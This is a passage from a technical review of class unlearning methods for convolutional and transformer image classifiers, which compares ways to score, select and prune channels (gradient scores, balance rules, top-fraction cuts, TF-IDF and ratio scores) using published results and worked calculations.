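Here θ_i is the weight and λ sets how gently it shrinks. With m = 8 and λ = 1, a weight 20 times as important to the forget images as to all the data shrinks to a twentieth of its size, while one seven times as important stays the same. Foster and colleagues call the multiple α, but it is unrelated to the gradient score.

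The loss depends on the correct label, so SSD needs labelled images. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) removes this requirement by replacing the loss with the sum of the squared outputs and using the absolute value of the gradient. Its results depend strongly on m. In its tests of removing the class "rocket" from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, values of m from 5 to 25 brought forget accuracy to 0% and kept retain accuracy between 74.72% and 76.10%. At m = 1, retain accuracy fell to 16.87%. At m = 50, the model still recognised 71.88% of the rockets.

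Having few images can have a similar effect to choosing the wrong m. I_f is an average, so with five images it is noisy, and the noise affects how many weights pass the threshold. The way the code batches images probably makes this worse. For the label-free variant, Muizz and colleagues average the gradients within a batch before taking the absolute value, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. On CIFAR-10, the batches for I_D hold 64 images, but with only five forget images, a batch for I_f holds at most five. Gradients cancel less in the smaller batch, which tends to make I_f too large relative to I_D.

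With few images, both versions ruined the network for some classes and barely changed it for others. On CIFAR-10, the label-free variant's average retain accuracy fell as low as 11.26%, about what a network would score if it gave the same label to every image from the nine retained classes. Muizz and colleagues also used the retrained model to choose SSD's best m between 5 and 50 for each number of images. With five images on CIFAR-10, Δ was still 87.47. A single m probably can't suit both the classes where the network collapses and those where it barely changes.

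This is weaker evidence against α than it first appears, because Xu and colleagues prune at most a fixed fraction of each layer. They may choose the wrong channels if the image is misleading, but they won't prune half the network as a result. Gradients from a few images can also be informative. On CIFAR-100, the label-free variant reached a Δ of 0.44 with five images, closer to retraining than UnAct's 1.37. However, that variant also used an importance estimate from the entire training set, and α doesn't include such a comparison.

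### Pooling several images

The obvious remedy is to score several images and combine the results. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation*, do this by counting. They score neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class output and passes it back through the network, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution to the next layer. For each image they list the k neurons with the highest scores. They then count how many lists each neuron appears in:

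$$C(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[p \in \text{top-}k(x_j)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if neuron p is in the list for image x_j and 0 otherwise, so a neuron that appears in 30 of 36 lists ranks above one that scores very high on a single image but appears in no other list. Chang and colleagues chose this count because the lists vary from image to image. Xu and colleagues assume that this variation is small.

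Chang and colleagues used 36 test images of the digit 1 from MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset, and cut off the most frequent neurons in one fully connected layer. Accuracy on the digit fell to 0%, while accuracy on the other digits was 97%, the same as after retraining. For a mini-ImageNet class, they used 33 images and also matched the retrained model. These results show that pooled scores can work. They don't show that pooling was necessary, because Chang and colleagues didn't compare pooled scores with scores from one image or report how much the lists overlapped. They also edited fully connected neurons instead of convolutional channels.

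The length of the lists also matters. With one common version of the scoring rule, cutting off about 12% of the neurons lowered accuracy on the digit 1 to 13% when each list held 50 neurons, but only to 89% when it held 100. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer lists let in less relevant neurons. Ties may also contribute, because when the lists are long, many neurons appear in all 36 and get the same count. On mini-ImageNet, however, lists of 150 worked better than lists of 100, so the best length has to be found by testing.

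Averaging α over images is simpler than counting how often a channel is in the top fraction, but it can give some images far too much weight. If the class output is a probability and there are two classes, the last-layer formula makes every α proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class. This factor is 0.0099 for an image the model classifies with 99% confidence and 0.24 for one at 60%, so the uncertain image would count about 24 times as much in the average. Counting avoids this because each image contributes one list of top channels, regardless of the size of its gradients.

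Pooling over five images of each class takes five times the compute of scoring one, which is still negligible next to retraining. The main reason to use only one image would be that no others are available, for example because the owner has already deleted the training data.

### Which images mislead

Misclassified images are a risk. The ResNet-18 models that Muizz and colleagues trained misclassify about 5% of test images on CIFAR-10, 15% on CIFAR-20 and 23% on CIFAR-100. If the model classifies an automobile as a truck, an activation score may mostly select channels it uses for trucks. α is less vulnerable because it uses the gradient of the automobile output whatever the model predicts, but that gradient flows through ReLUs that still reflect the mistake. The transformer version of UnAct is the most vulnerable because it uses no label and treats the class with the highest average logit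 on the forget images as the forget class. If the only image is misclassified, it would remove the wrong class.

An image can also be correctly classified but atypical. The network may recognise an unusual automobile by its number plate or the road beneath it, and the ranking would then miss channels that respond to wheels and windscreens. *PeriUn* (2026) proposes unlearning selectively from unusual, or peripheral, samples, because forgetting a few well-chosen samples may be enough to mimic a retrained model. These samples may still be unsuitable for ranking channels, because the model may recognise a memorised image through channels that matter little to the rest of the class.

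Images with several objects cause a different error. Suppose a photograph shows a small person beside a large bus, and the aim is to score channels for "person" in ResNet-18's last layer, where each feature map has 7 × 7 = 49 positions. One channel has a person weight of 0.5 and is open at 40 positions, mostly because of the bus. Another has a weight of 1.0 and is open at the 10 positions that the person covers. With equal batch-normalisation factors, the first channel's score is proportional to 0.5 × 40/49 = 0.41 and the second's to 1.0 × 10/49 = 0.20, so the bus makes the less relevant channel score higher. Using the class output doesn't prevent this, because α averages over the whole image. Cropping the photograph to the person would help.

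Xu and colleagues also use one image for each retained class, so the risk extends to those classes. An unrepresentative image can fail to protect a channel the class needs, or protect one it doesn't need.

### A check on a handful of images

Anyone using the procedure can measure the agreement that Xu and colleagues judged by eye. Take five or ten correctly classified images of the forget class that differ in viewpoint and background, and compute α on each. In every layer to be pruned, take each image's top fraction δ of channels and calculate what share of them any two images have in common. Two random sets would share a fraction δ on average, so the overlap o is easier to interpret after rescaling:

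$$\frac{o - \delta}{1 - \delta}$$

This score is 0 when the overlap is what chance would produce and 1 when the sets are identical. If δ is 20% and two images share 70% of their top channels, the score is (0.7 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.625. There is no established cut-off, but a low score means the choice of image will strongly affect which channels the procedure prunes. If one image has low scores with all the others, it is probably atypical. If the scores are low between all the images, pooling them is safer than picking one.

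A useful control is to repeat the calculation with images of other classes, still taking the gradient of the forget class's output. If those images give the same ranking, as they must in the simple last-layer design where α doesn't depend on the image, a high overlap is not evidence that one image represents the class. A more direct test is to use each image's ranking to prune a separate copy of the network, then compare the copies' forget and retain accuracy on validation images. If the accuracies are close, the choice of image matters little for that class, even if the sets of channels differ.

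## Cutting the ranking at a top fraction and choosing the layers

After scoring every channel in a layer, Xu and colleagues mark the top fraction, δ, as important for the class. The mark is binary, so all marked channels count equally from then on, whatever their rank. The method repeats these steps in each of the last σ convolutional layers, where σ is the layer depth (unrelated to the σ of batch normalisation).

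In a layer with 512 channels, a δ of 0.05 marks 26 channels (25.6 before rounding). The last four main convolutional layers of ResNet-18 have 512 channels each, and the one before them has 256. With σ = 5, the procedure therefore marks 4 × 26 + 13 = 117 of 2,304 channels. The number of layers is slightly ambiguous, because Xu and colleagues write of the last σ layers, but the loop in their pseudocode runs from layer L − σ to layer L, which is σ + 1 layers if both ends count. Either way, the total is an upper limit on what the procedure prunes, because the balance rule then spares any marked channel that also matters for a retained class.

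### The published values

| Task | Network | δ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face attributes | ResNet | 0.08 to 0.3 | 5 to 7 |
| Segmentation (labelling every pixel) | DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50 | 0.09 | 26 |
| Object detection | YOLOv5s | 0.05 | 18 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | ResNet-18 | 0.6 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 0.2 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet20 | 0.08 | 5 |

Xu and colleagues give no rule for choosing these values, which differ widely. On MNIST, the "top" fraction is more than half of each layer, or about 307 channels out of 512. The same fraction can also mark very different numbers of channels in different networks. A δ of 0.08 marks about five of the 64 channels in each of the last layers of a standard ResNet20, while in ResNet-18 it would mark about 41. For segmentation, Xu and colleagues also left the last two convolutional layers alone, without saying why.

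The settings change with the retained attributes, even when the target stays the same. Forgetting "mouth slightly open" used δ = 0.1 and σ = 5 when baldness was the only other attribute, but δ = 0.18 and σ = 7 when the others were having no beard and wearing a hat. For forgetting "no beard", δ rose from 0.1 to 0.25 when "mouth slightly open" replaced "smiling" among the retained attributes. Settings that work for one set of classes may therefore need retuning for another.

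The paper's only general advice is to choose "appropriately large" values of δ. This is based on a test in which the model had to forget smiling and kept its accuracy on eyeglasses at large values as long as the balance rule was on. That model had only two attributes to retain. The balance rule applies the same δ to every retained class, so raising δ marks more channels for the forget class but also protects more channels for the others. With 99 retained classes, a large δ might protect almost every channel and leave the forget class recognisable.

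### Why each layer gets its own cut

The alternative is to rank the channels of all layers in one list and cut it once. This doesn't work with raw gradient scores because their scales differ between layers, partly because α averages the gradient over positions. Suppose raising a channel's activation by one unit at every position raises the class output by 0.32. Then α is 0.32/16 = 0.02 for a 4 × 4 feature map, but 0.32/64 = 0.005 for an 8 × 8 one. Late feature maps are usually smaller, so late channels would tend to fill the top of a shared list even if earlier ones had the same total effect.

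Rescaling the scores helps, but a single cut can still take too many channels from one layer. *Structured Channel Network Pruning with Bi-Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2026), which is about shrinking networks, normalises the scores and then sets one threshold for all the layers. If this leaves a layer with fewer channels than a set minimum, a repair step restores the highest-scoring discarded ones. *PruneForget* (2026), which combines unlearning with shrinking, reports uneven pruning across layers. Its baseline method thinned the final layer of ResNet-18 aggressively when pruning from a shared list, whereas the unlearning version kept noticeably more channels in the deeper stages.

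Cutting within each layer avoids both problems, since no layer can lose more than a fraction δ of its channels. But every layer gets the same quota, whether it has many class-specific channels or hardly any. The balance rule partly corrects this by sparing more channels in the earlier layers, where classes share more.

### Why late layers

Xu and colleagues prefer late layers because they view a convolutional network as a low-level feature extractor followed by a high-level classifier. They argue that removing information from the classifier will generally not hurt the other classes.

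Later measurements in *Unmerge* (2026) support this. Tang, Tan and Khanna remove groups of related classes, such as five kinds of tree, by subtracting from the weights an estimate of what the network learned from them. In a ResNet-50, forgetting was just as effective when they left at least the first 35 convolutional layers unedited, and accuracy on the other classes was 2 to 5 points higher than when they edited every layer. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, the main activation patterns for the forget and retained images overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 in the first two of the network's four stages and by 0.4 to 0.6 in the last. Late layers are therefore easier to edit selectively, but even there the forget class shares about half of its patterns with other classes. Tang and colleagues add that forgetting something like a colour or a texture would require editing earlier layers.

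*Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) instead makes most of its edit in the middle of the network. It computes a statistic for each layer and favours layers where the value is between 2 and 4. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, 80% of the values for middle layers fell in this range, but only 25% of those for late layers did. These figures explain where the method makes its edit, but they don't compare how well a network forgets when the middle or late layers are edited, so they are weaker evidence than the accuracies from *Unmerge*.

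### How many layers

Xu and colleagues argue that pruning one layer is not enough. They plotted the outputs of the last two layers of a VGG11 network, and the images formed similar clusters in both. Someone with full access to the model could therefore still identify the forgotten class from the penultimate layer's outputs if only the last layer had been edited. Pruning only the last layer also failed to bring forget accuracy to zero in their tests on faces.

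UnAct seems to contradict this, because it brings forget accuracy on ResNet-18 to 0% by editing only the last residual block. But that edit changes both the filters that produce the block's output channels and the classifier weights that take those channels as input. Muizz and colleagues tested each change separately on the same channels, and found that only the two together removed the class on all three datasets. Changing only the filters left forget accuracy between 20.6% and 51.7%. Changing only the classifier weights left it at 0.6% on CIFAR-10, 20.2% on CIFAR-20 and 41.4% on CIFAR-100.

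Xu and colleagues prune filters, so the filters-only result is the closer comparison, and it agrees with theirs. This is probably because the shortcut carries part of a channel's signal around the edited filter. When they pruned only the last layer of AlexNet and VGG13, which have no shortcuts, accuracy on one ImageNet class (tench, a fish) fell almost to zero. Pruning one layer can therefore be enough to stop a network from predicting a class, depending on the network's design. This doesn't answer their point about the penultimate layer, which concerns what the features still contain rather than what the model predicts.

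Editing too few layers can also fail in transformers. When Muizz and colleagues edited the last two blocks of ViT-B/16 instead of the last four, Δ rose from 11.49 to 44.24, mostly because the model still recognised 41% of the forget images. *GROM* (2026) reports that language models also forgot too little when only the last one or two layers of a selected band were edited. Editing early layers ruined the model, and extending the band towards earlier layers did not improve the results.

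Instead of a sharp boundary, the strength of the edit can grow with depth. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, edit every stage of the network with a strength of

$$s_\ell = \frac{\ell}{L}\,\max(0,\ 2a_\ell - 1)$$

where ℓ is the stage, L is the number of stages, and a_ℓ is how accurately a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that stage's features, separates forget images from retained ones. If the probe is 70% accurate at the second of five stages, the strength is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If it is 95% accurate at the last stage, the strength is 0.9. On CIFAR-10, their edited ResNet-18 had a forget accuracy of 0% and a retain accuracy of 86.20%, against 85.96% after retraining. They edit the earlier stages because they want to remove the class from the network's features as well as its predictions, and they still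 edit those stages only lightly.

A method that needs a definite σ could set it by measuring where the layers become class-specific. Tang and colleagues start editing at the depth where the overlap between forget and retained images begins to fall steeply. *Unlearning Comparator* (2025) describes a similar "elbow layer". In an experiment there, users froze everything up to that layer, reset the later layers and fine-tuned them on the retained classes. This converged about 30% faster than ordinary fine-tuning. Either measurement could justify a particular σ, though neither work tests it on pruning by α.

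### A fixed fraction or a score threshold

A method can select every channel whose score exceeds a threshold instead of taking a fixed share of the channels. SSD does this with individual weights, and its multiple m sets the threshold. The number of weights changed depends on the scores, so the size of the edit is unknown until SSD has computed them.

Cutting the ranking at a top fraction δ sets in advance how many channels are marked. In a layer of 512 channels, δ = 0.05 marks 26, regardless of the number of images or the scale of the scores. The fraction doesn't limit the loss of accuracy, because removing even a few channels can do a lot of damage if other classes depend on them.

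Good thresholds vary more between datasets. When Muizz and colleagues tuned SSD, the best m was 8 on CIFAR-10, 15 on CIFAR-20 and 50 on CIFAR-100. They also tuned the number of images per batch, which affects the importance scores, but the shift remains with batches of 64 alone, where the best values were 6, 8 and 50. A small error in m can have a large effect. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, Δ was 0.29 at m = 8 and 93.49 at m = 10, which is almost the same as not editing the model.

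Foster and colleagues used a value of 10 for all their CIFAR tests on ResNet-18, after an automated search on two classes. They used 50 for faces, and 5 or 25 for a transformer. They acknowledge that finding good values is a practical limitation, but note that the values stay within one order of magnitude. The CIFAR-10 result shows that this range is too wide to help much.

Muizz and colleagues also tested how well settings carry over by choosing them on two of the datasets and applying them to the third. UnAct's Δ was never above 3.46, while Δ reached 32.42 for SSD and 93.72 for its label-free variant, LFSSD. When they chose one setting for each method using all three datasets, the worst Δ was 3.46 for UnAct, 3.84 for LFSSD and 12.29 for SSD. A threshold can therefore work across datasets, but a setting that does well on two of them may fail badly on the third.

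A threshold can fit the number of channels edited to the class. A fraction that marks 26 channels includes 16 unneeded ones if only ten matter to the class, and misses 34 if 60 matter. The right fraction also depends on how the model was trained. *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* weakens the top 5% of channels in each layer, which left a forget accuracy of 43.30% in an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and 0% in one trained with a penalty that makes the filters less alike. In the second model, weakening just the top 4% left 1.7%.

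### Repeated rounds and coverage

UnAct also selects a fixed fraction of the channels, but can do so in several rounds. Muizz and colleagues tried five fractions with four different numbers of rounds. The table gives the average Δ for CIFAR-10 when each round multiplies the selected channels' weights by 0.01.

| Top fraction per round | Channels per round | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
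|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 256 | 0.58 | 5.90 | 7.10 | 7.22 |
| 25% | 128 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 52 | 61.56 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 26 | 80.79 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 6 | 89.96 | 78.66 | 52.65 | 0.08 |

Weakening the top 25% of channels in a single round gives 0.15, while weakening the top 10% gives 61.56, so the model retains most of the class. Weakening the top 1% does almost nothing in one round but gives the best result after 20. A weakened channel has a lower score in the next round, so later rounds mostly weaken new channels.

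What matters most is therefore coverage, the share of channels that the method has touched at least once over all its rounds. If M_t is the set of channels selected in round t, each round selects m channels, and the layer has N, then the coverage after k rounds is

$$\Gamma_k = \frac{1}{N}\left|\bigcup_{t=1}^{k} M_t\right| \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{km}{N}\right)$$

Coverage reaches the bound km/N only if every round selects new channels. Selecting 6 of 512 channels in each of 20 rounds covers at most 120 channels, or 23%. One round of the top 25% covers a similar number, 128, and five rounds of the top 5% cover at most 130. All three settings have a Δ of 0.15 or less. Ten rounds of the top 1% cover at most 60 channels, and the result is nearly as poor as that of one round of the top 10%, which covers 52.

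The extra rounds gain little once the coverage is the same. The difference between 0.15 and 0.08 is tiny, and in a timing test on one class, 20 rounds took 18.27 seconds while one round of the top 25% took 0.58 seconds. Making a single cut, as Xu and colleagues do, is therefore not much of a handicap if δ is large enough.

Too much coverage damages the retained classes, and the safe range narrows as the number of classes grows. On CIFAR-10, one round of pruning the top 50% of channels gives a Δ of 0.58. On CIFAR-100, Δ is 17.15 for the top 50%, 4.17 for the top 25%, 1.14 for the top 10% and 11.62 for the top 5%. The same 512 channels are shared among ten times as many classes on CIFAR-100, so each channel is less specific to any one class. On CIFAR-10, the top 25% of channels carry 84% of the forget class's activation and 19% of the retained classes' activation. On CIFAR-100, they carry 64%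 and 25%.

Xu and colleagues' values follow the same pattern. They used a δ of 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 on CIFAR-100, close to UnAct's best single-round fractions of 25% and 10%. The agreement may be partly luck, since Xu and colleagues pruned several layers of a smaller network, applied the balance rule and fine-tuned afterwards.

*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with a pruning ratio of 0.3 to 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.7 on CIFAR-100. The paper studies how to make a jointly trained model forget some participants' data, and its ratio is the share of parameters that the remaining data doesn't need. This differs from the share of parameters most important to a forget class, so the two results don't conflict.

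### Choosing the settings without a retrained model

Picking the setting with the lowest Δ requires a retrained model, which unlearning is meant to avoid. Muizz and colleagues tested a simpler rule, which picks the setting with the highest retain accuracy among those with a forget accuracy of 0. It works because a retrained model never predicts the removed class, so its forget accuracy is 0 and only its retain accuracy is unknown. As long as the edited models don't exceed that retain accuracy, the one with the highest retain accuracy is also the closest to the retrained model.

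They applied the rule to UnAct, SSD and LFSSD on three datasets, and it gave the best setting in eight of the nine cases. The exception was UnAct on CIFAR-10, where it gave a setting with a Δ of 0.11 when the best setting had 0.08. The rule can go wrong when a setting's retain accuracy is higher than the retrained model's, or when the best setting still leaves a small forget accuracy.

The rule still needs labelled images of the retained classes to measure retain accuracy, even though UnAct itself uses none. Muizz and colleagues measured it on the same test images they used for their final results, so anyone using the method in practice should set aside a separate validation set. Forget accuracy also needs to be measured on enough images, because a measured 0% on 100 images of the class is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

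The same approach should suit δ and σ. The scores don't depend on either, so one set of scores is enough to try every combination. Pruning takes a fraction of a second, and measuring the accuracy of each pruned copy takes most of the time. If no setting brings forget accuracy to 0, perhaps because the balance rule spares too many channels, the user has to decide how much retain accuracy to give up for more forgetting.

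Without labelled retained images, the choice has to be based on the forget class alone. Tang and colleagues can usually set the strength of their edit from the accuracy on the forget images. The equivalent for pruning would be to raise δ until forget accuracy reaches 0 and then stop, since further pruning could only harm the other classes.

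## Sparing the channels that other classes use

A channel can rank near the top for the forget class and still matter to other classes. Muizz and colleagues measured this sharing in the last block of ResNet-18. They took the quarter of channels most active on the forget class and calculated how much of the block's total activation these channels carry, on forget images and on retained ones. They also gave each channel a selectivity score

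$$\rho = \frac{a_f - a_r}{a_f + a_r}$$

where a_f is the channel's mean activation on forget images and a_r is its mean on retained images. A channel that responds only to the forget class scores 1, and one that responds equally to both groups scores 0.

| Dataset | Share of forget-class activation | Share of retained activation | Ratio | Mean selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 19.1% | 4.38 | 0.574 |
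| CIFAR-20 | 74.6% | 23.4% | 3.19 | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.0% | 25.2% | 2.54 | 0.298 |

A random quarter of the channels would carry about 25% of the retained activation. On CIFAR-10, the quarter ranked highest by forget-class activation carries less than that, so this ranking already avoids some channels that other classes use. On CIFAR-100, the ranking does no better than chance. When UnAct removes several CIFAR-100 classes one after another, it loses about 1.4 points of retain accuracy per class, which Muizz and colleagues attribute partly to heavier channel sharing among the 100 classes.

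Averaging over the retained classes can also hide the fact that the forget class shares a channel with a similar class. Suppose a channel in a CIFAR-100 model is equally active on maples and oaks and silent on the other 98 classes. If maples are the forget class, a_r is only 1/99 of a_f, and ρ is 0.98. The channel looks almost perfectly specific to maples, but pruning it could ruin the model's recognition of oaks. To avoid this, a method has to check the retained classes one by one, as the balance rule does.

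### The balance rule

Xu and colleagues mark the top fraction of channels for every class, not just the forget class. They then give each channel a value for each class t:

$$v_t = \begin{cases} |Y| & \text{if the channel is marked for } t \text{ and } t \text{ is the forget class} \\ -1 & \text{if the channel is marked for } t \text{ and } t \text{ is a retained class} \\ 0 & \text{if the channel is not marked for } t \end{cases}$$

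Here |Y| is the number of classes. They add up a channel's values and prune it only if the total is exactly |Y|.

With ten classes, a channel marked only for the forget class has a total of 10, so the rule prunes it. If the channel is also marked for three retained classes, the total is 7 and the channel stays. Any channel not marked for the forget class has a total of 0 or less.

The arithmetic amounts to a set difference. If S_t is the set of channels marked for class t in some layer, and f is the forget class, the rule prunes

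$$P = S_f \setminus \bigcup_{t \neq f} S_t$$

A single retained class is therefore enough to keep a channel from being pruned, even if the channel only just made that class's top fraction. The total also shows how many retained classes share the channel, but the rule doesn't use this count. A more lenient version could prune at totals of 9 or 10, allowing one retained class to share the channel.

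The set difference needs at least one labelled image of every class, so the procedure takes at least 10 images for CIFAR-10, 100 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

The printed rule has a flaw when there are two forget classes. A channel marked for both, and for no retained class, totals 2|Y|, but the rule prunes only channels that total exactly |Y|, so it spares a channel it should prune. Xu and colleagues removed two face attributes at once, "no beard" and "eyeglasses", and report that accuracy on both fell to 0%. Either their code differs from the printed rule, or pruning the channels marked for just one of the two attributes was enough. With δ = 0.1 and unrelated attributes, only about a tenth of one attribute's marked channels would also be marked for the other. The flaw would matter more for similar classes such as maples and oaks, which probably share many channels. Pruning at any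 positive multiple of |Y| fixes it, because there are always fewer than |Y| retained classes to subtract.

### How many channels are left to prune

Xu and colleagues don't report how many channels the balance rule prunes. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose each class's marked channels were a random fraction δ of the layer, chosen independently of the other classes. The chance that a channel is marked for the forget class is δ, and the chance that it is not marked for any of the other K − 1 classes is (1 − δ)^(K−1). In a layer with N channels, the expected number to prune is

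$$N\,\delta\,(1-\delta)^{K-1}$$

The derivative with respect to δ is proportional to 1 − Kδ, so the yield is largest at δ = 1/K and falls beyond that.

| Classes | Channels in the layer | δ | Marked for the forget class | Expected to be pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 0.1 | 51 | 41 |
| 3 | 512 | 0.3 | 154 | 75 |
| 10 | 512 | 0.1 | 51 | 20 |
| 10 | 512 | 0.6 | 307 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.2 | 13 | 1.7 |
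| 100 | 64 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.001 |

The last three rows use the settings that Xu and colleagues chose for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If the classes were independent, the MNIST and CIFAR-100 settings would leave almost nothing to prune.

Real classes aren't independent, and their overlap can raise or lower the number of channels left to prune. If the retained classes mostly rely on the same general-purpose channels, together they protect fewer channels than they would if they were independent, leaving more to prune. If one retained class closely resembles the forget class, it may protect nearly every channel the forget class uses. Unrepresentative images probably also reduce the number left to prune, because they can lead retained classes to protect channels wrongly. If each of 99 retained classes had an independent 1% chance of wrongly protecting a given channel, the channel would have a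 63% chance of being spared.

Another of their experiments gave a result far from what independence predicts. They built the graph for class 0 of ImageNet in a ResNet-18, with δ = 0.05, both with and without the balance rule. Applying the rule removed channel 297 in the last layer, and fewer channels remained in the earlier layers than in the later ones. Some channels did remain, though the independent model predicts essentially none if all 999 other classes count. Either ImageNet classes overlap very unevenly, or the balanced graph took only some of them into account.

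The rule prunes a channel only if it is marked for exactly one class, so the same channel can never be pruned for two forget classes. In a layer with N channels and K classes, the average number of prunable channels per class is therefore at most N/K, however the classes overlap. That is about 51 channels for ten classes in a 512-channel layer, about 5 for a hundred classes in the same layer, and 0.64 for a hundred classes in a 64-channel layer. In the last case, at least 36 of the 100 classes have no channel to prune.

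UnAct's results suggest that pruning so few channels may not be enough. One round on the top 52 channels left most of the forget class intact on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100, weakening the top six channels once only lowered the distance to retraining from 81.39 to 58.57. The comparison is rough, because UnAct edits only the last block and, in the CIFAR-100 test, multiplied the weights by 0.3 instead of deleting them. Pruning a few channels in each of five layers could do more. Still, a class may depend mostly on channels it shares with other classes, which the balance rule can't prune.

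If the rule did prune very little on MNIST and CIFAR-100, something else must explain why the attacks on those edited models failed. If the fine-tuning that followed pruning used only retained images, it could have caused much of the forgetting by itself. Measuring forget accuracy after pruning but before fine-tuning would separate their effects, but Xu and colleagues don't report it.

### Whether large settings are safe

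The advice to use large values of δ and σ is based on a model with three face attributes, where the expected yield rises until δ reaches about 0.33. Xu and colleagues used only smaller values for faces, so raising δ should have helped. The yield peaks at 0.1 with ten classes and at 0.01 with a hundred, and raising δ past these peaks would probably weaken forgetting.

A large δ also limits pruning, even without assuming independence. At δ = 0.6, any single retained class protects 60% of the layer, so the rule can prune at most 40%. At δ = 1, every channel is marked for every class and the rule prunes nothing. Retain accuracy would then stay high, so steady retain accuracy at large δ doesn't show that the setting works unless forget accuracy is also low.

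The advice on σ is safer. The rule applies to each layer separately, so searching more layers can only add channels to prune. This is risky because pruning a channel in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and scores computed on the unedited network don't reflect that change.

Much of the difficulty with δ comes from using it both to mark channels for the forget class and to protect channels for the retained classes. The rule could instead use a fraction δ_f for marking and a smaller fraction δ_r for protecting. The expected number of channels to prune would then be Nδ_f(1 − δ_r)^(K−1). For ten classes and 512 channels, setting both fractions to 0.2 leaves about 14 channels to prune, while lowering δ_r to 0.05 leaves about 65. Lowering δ_r would give the retained classes less protection, so the two values would need tuning together on validation images.

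### The comparison on faces

Xu and colleagues tested the balance rule in four settings, each with one face attribute to forget and two to keep. When they pruned only the last layer, the model still recognised the target attribute to some extent. When they pruned several layers without the balance rule, accuracy fell to 0% on the target but also fell on the other attributes. With the balance rule, accuracy on the target still fell to 0%, but the model kept most of its accuracy on the other attributes.

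They give one figure for the damage without the balance rule, from a related test in which they made the model forget the smiling attribute. With δ = 0.1 and σ = 5, accuracy on eyeglasses fell to 81%. A model trained on the same three attributes had scored 97.43% before any editing, so the loss was probably about 16 points. With the rule, they saw no such drop, even at larger values of δ and σ.

The balance rule prunes fewer channels than the unbalanced version, so part of its advantage could come from editing less. A good control would spare the same number of marked channels at random. Under the independent model, the rule would spare only 19% of the marked channels at δ = 0.1 with three attributes. If the true figure is close to that, the choice of channels probably matters more than the number. At δ = 0.3 the rule would spare about half, and it would be less clear whether the choice or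 the number explains the advantage.

The comparison therefore supports the rule for two retained attributes, but it provides little evidence about models with many classes, where the rule may spare too many channels.

### Scores that weigh the other classes

A method can lower a channel's score according to how much the other classes use it, instead of ruling out every channel that a retained class uses. It can then still select a fixed number of channels, even if none of them is used only by the forget class.

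Wang and colleagues borrow a formula from document search called TF-IDF. It ranks a word highly for a document if the word is frequent there and rare in other documents. In their version, channels take the place of words and classes take the place of documents:

$$\text{TF-IDF}_j = \frac{A_{f,j}}{\sum_i A_{f,i}}\;\log\frac{1+K}{1+n_j}$$

A_{f,j} is the mean activation of channel j on the forget class, after a ReLU and average pooling. The count n_j is the number of classes on which the channel is at least as active as the average channel in its layer. With ten classes and natural logarithms, the second factor is 1.70 if n_j is 1, 0.61 if it is 5, and 0 if it is 10. A channel that is at or above its layer's average on every class therefore scores 0, however strongly it responds to the forget class.

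The penalty for sharing a channel with one or two other classes is small, so a very active shared channel can outrank a weaker one that only the forget class uses. Wang and colleagues prune between 5% and 15% of the channels, depending on the network and dataset. Pruning lowered accuracy on the retained classes from 83.33% to 20.79% for a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, and they relied on fine-tuning to restore it.

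To compute its activation difference, *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* takes the highest activation anywhere in the channel's feature map for each image x, a_j(x), and compares the averages:

$$D_j = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\big[a_j(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retained}}\big[a_j(x)\big]$$

The difference favours channels with large activations overall. A channel that averages 10 on the forget class and 8 on the others has a D of 2, so it ranks above one that averages 1.5 on the forget class and 0 on the others.

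The method partly makes up for this by weakening the selected channels by different amounts. If it selects n channels, it multiplies the weights of the one ranked k-th by 1 − S_k, where

$$S_k = \max\left(\lambda,\; 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

With 26 selected channels and λ = 0.4, the top channel keeps 4% of its weight, the thirteenth keeps 50%, and every channel from the sixteenth on keeps 60%, so the least specific channels keep more of their function. On CIFAR-10, this gentler edit reduced forget accuracy to 0% and left retain accuracy 24 points higher than removing the same share of channels completely did.

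Dividing is the other simple option. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, remove abilities from language models by pruning neurons with a high ratio of forget importance to retain importance:

$$R_j = \frac{I_{f,j}}{I_{r,j} + \varepsilon}$$

The importance I is usually the mean absolute activation on a dataset, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They mostly prune 2% of the neurons at a time and recompute the scores after each step, because other neurons can compensate for those already removed. In one 6.7-billion-parameter language model, they lowered accuracy on computer code by about 35% with a 5% loss on general text. They also removed the bird classes from vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and found that birds were relatively easy to separate from the other classes.

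Unlike the difference, the ratio doesn't depend on a channel's overall scale, so channels that are nearly inactive on every class can have very high ratios. A channel that averages 0.01 on the forget class and 0.0001 on the others has a ratio of about 100, although removing it would barely affect any class. Such channels take up places in the top fraction but contribute almost nothing to forgetting.

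Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, set out both scores alongside a weighted difference:

$$\max(w\,s_f - s_r,\; 0)$$

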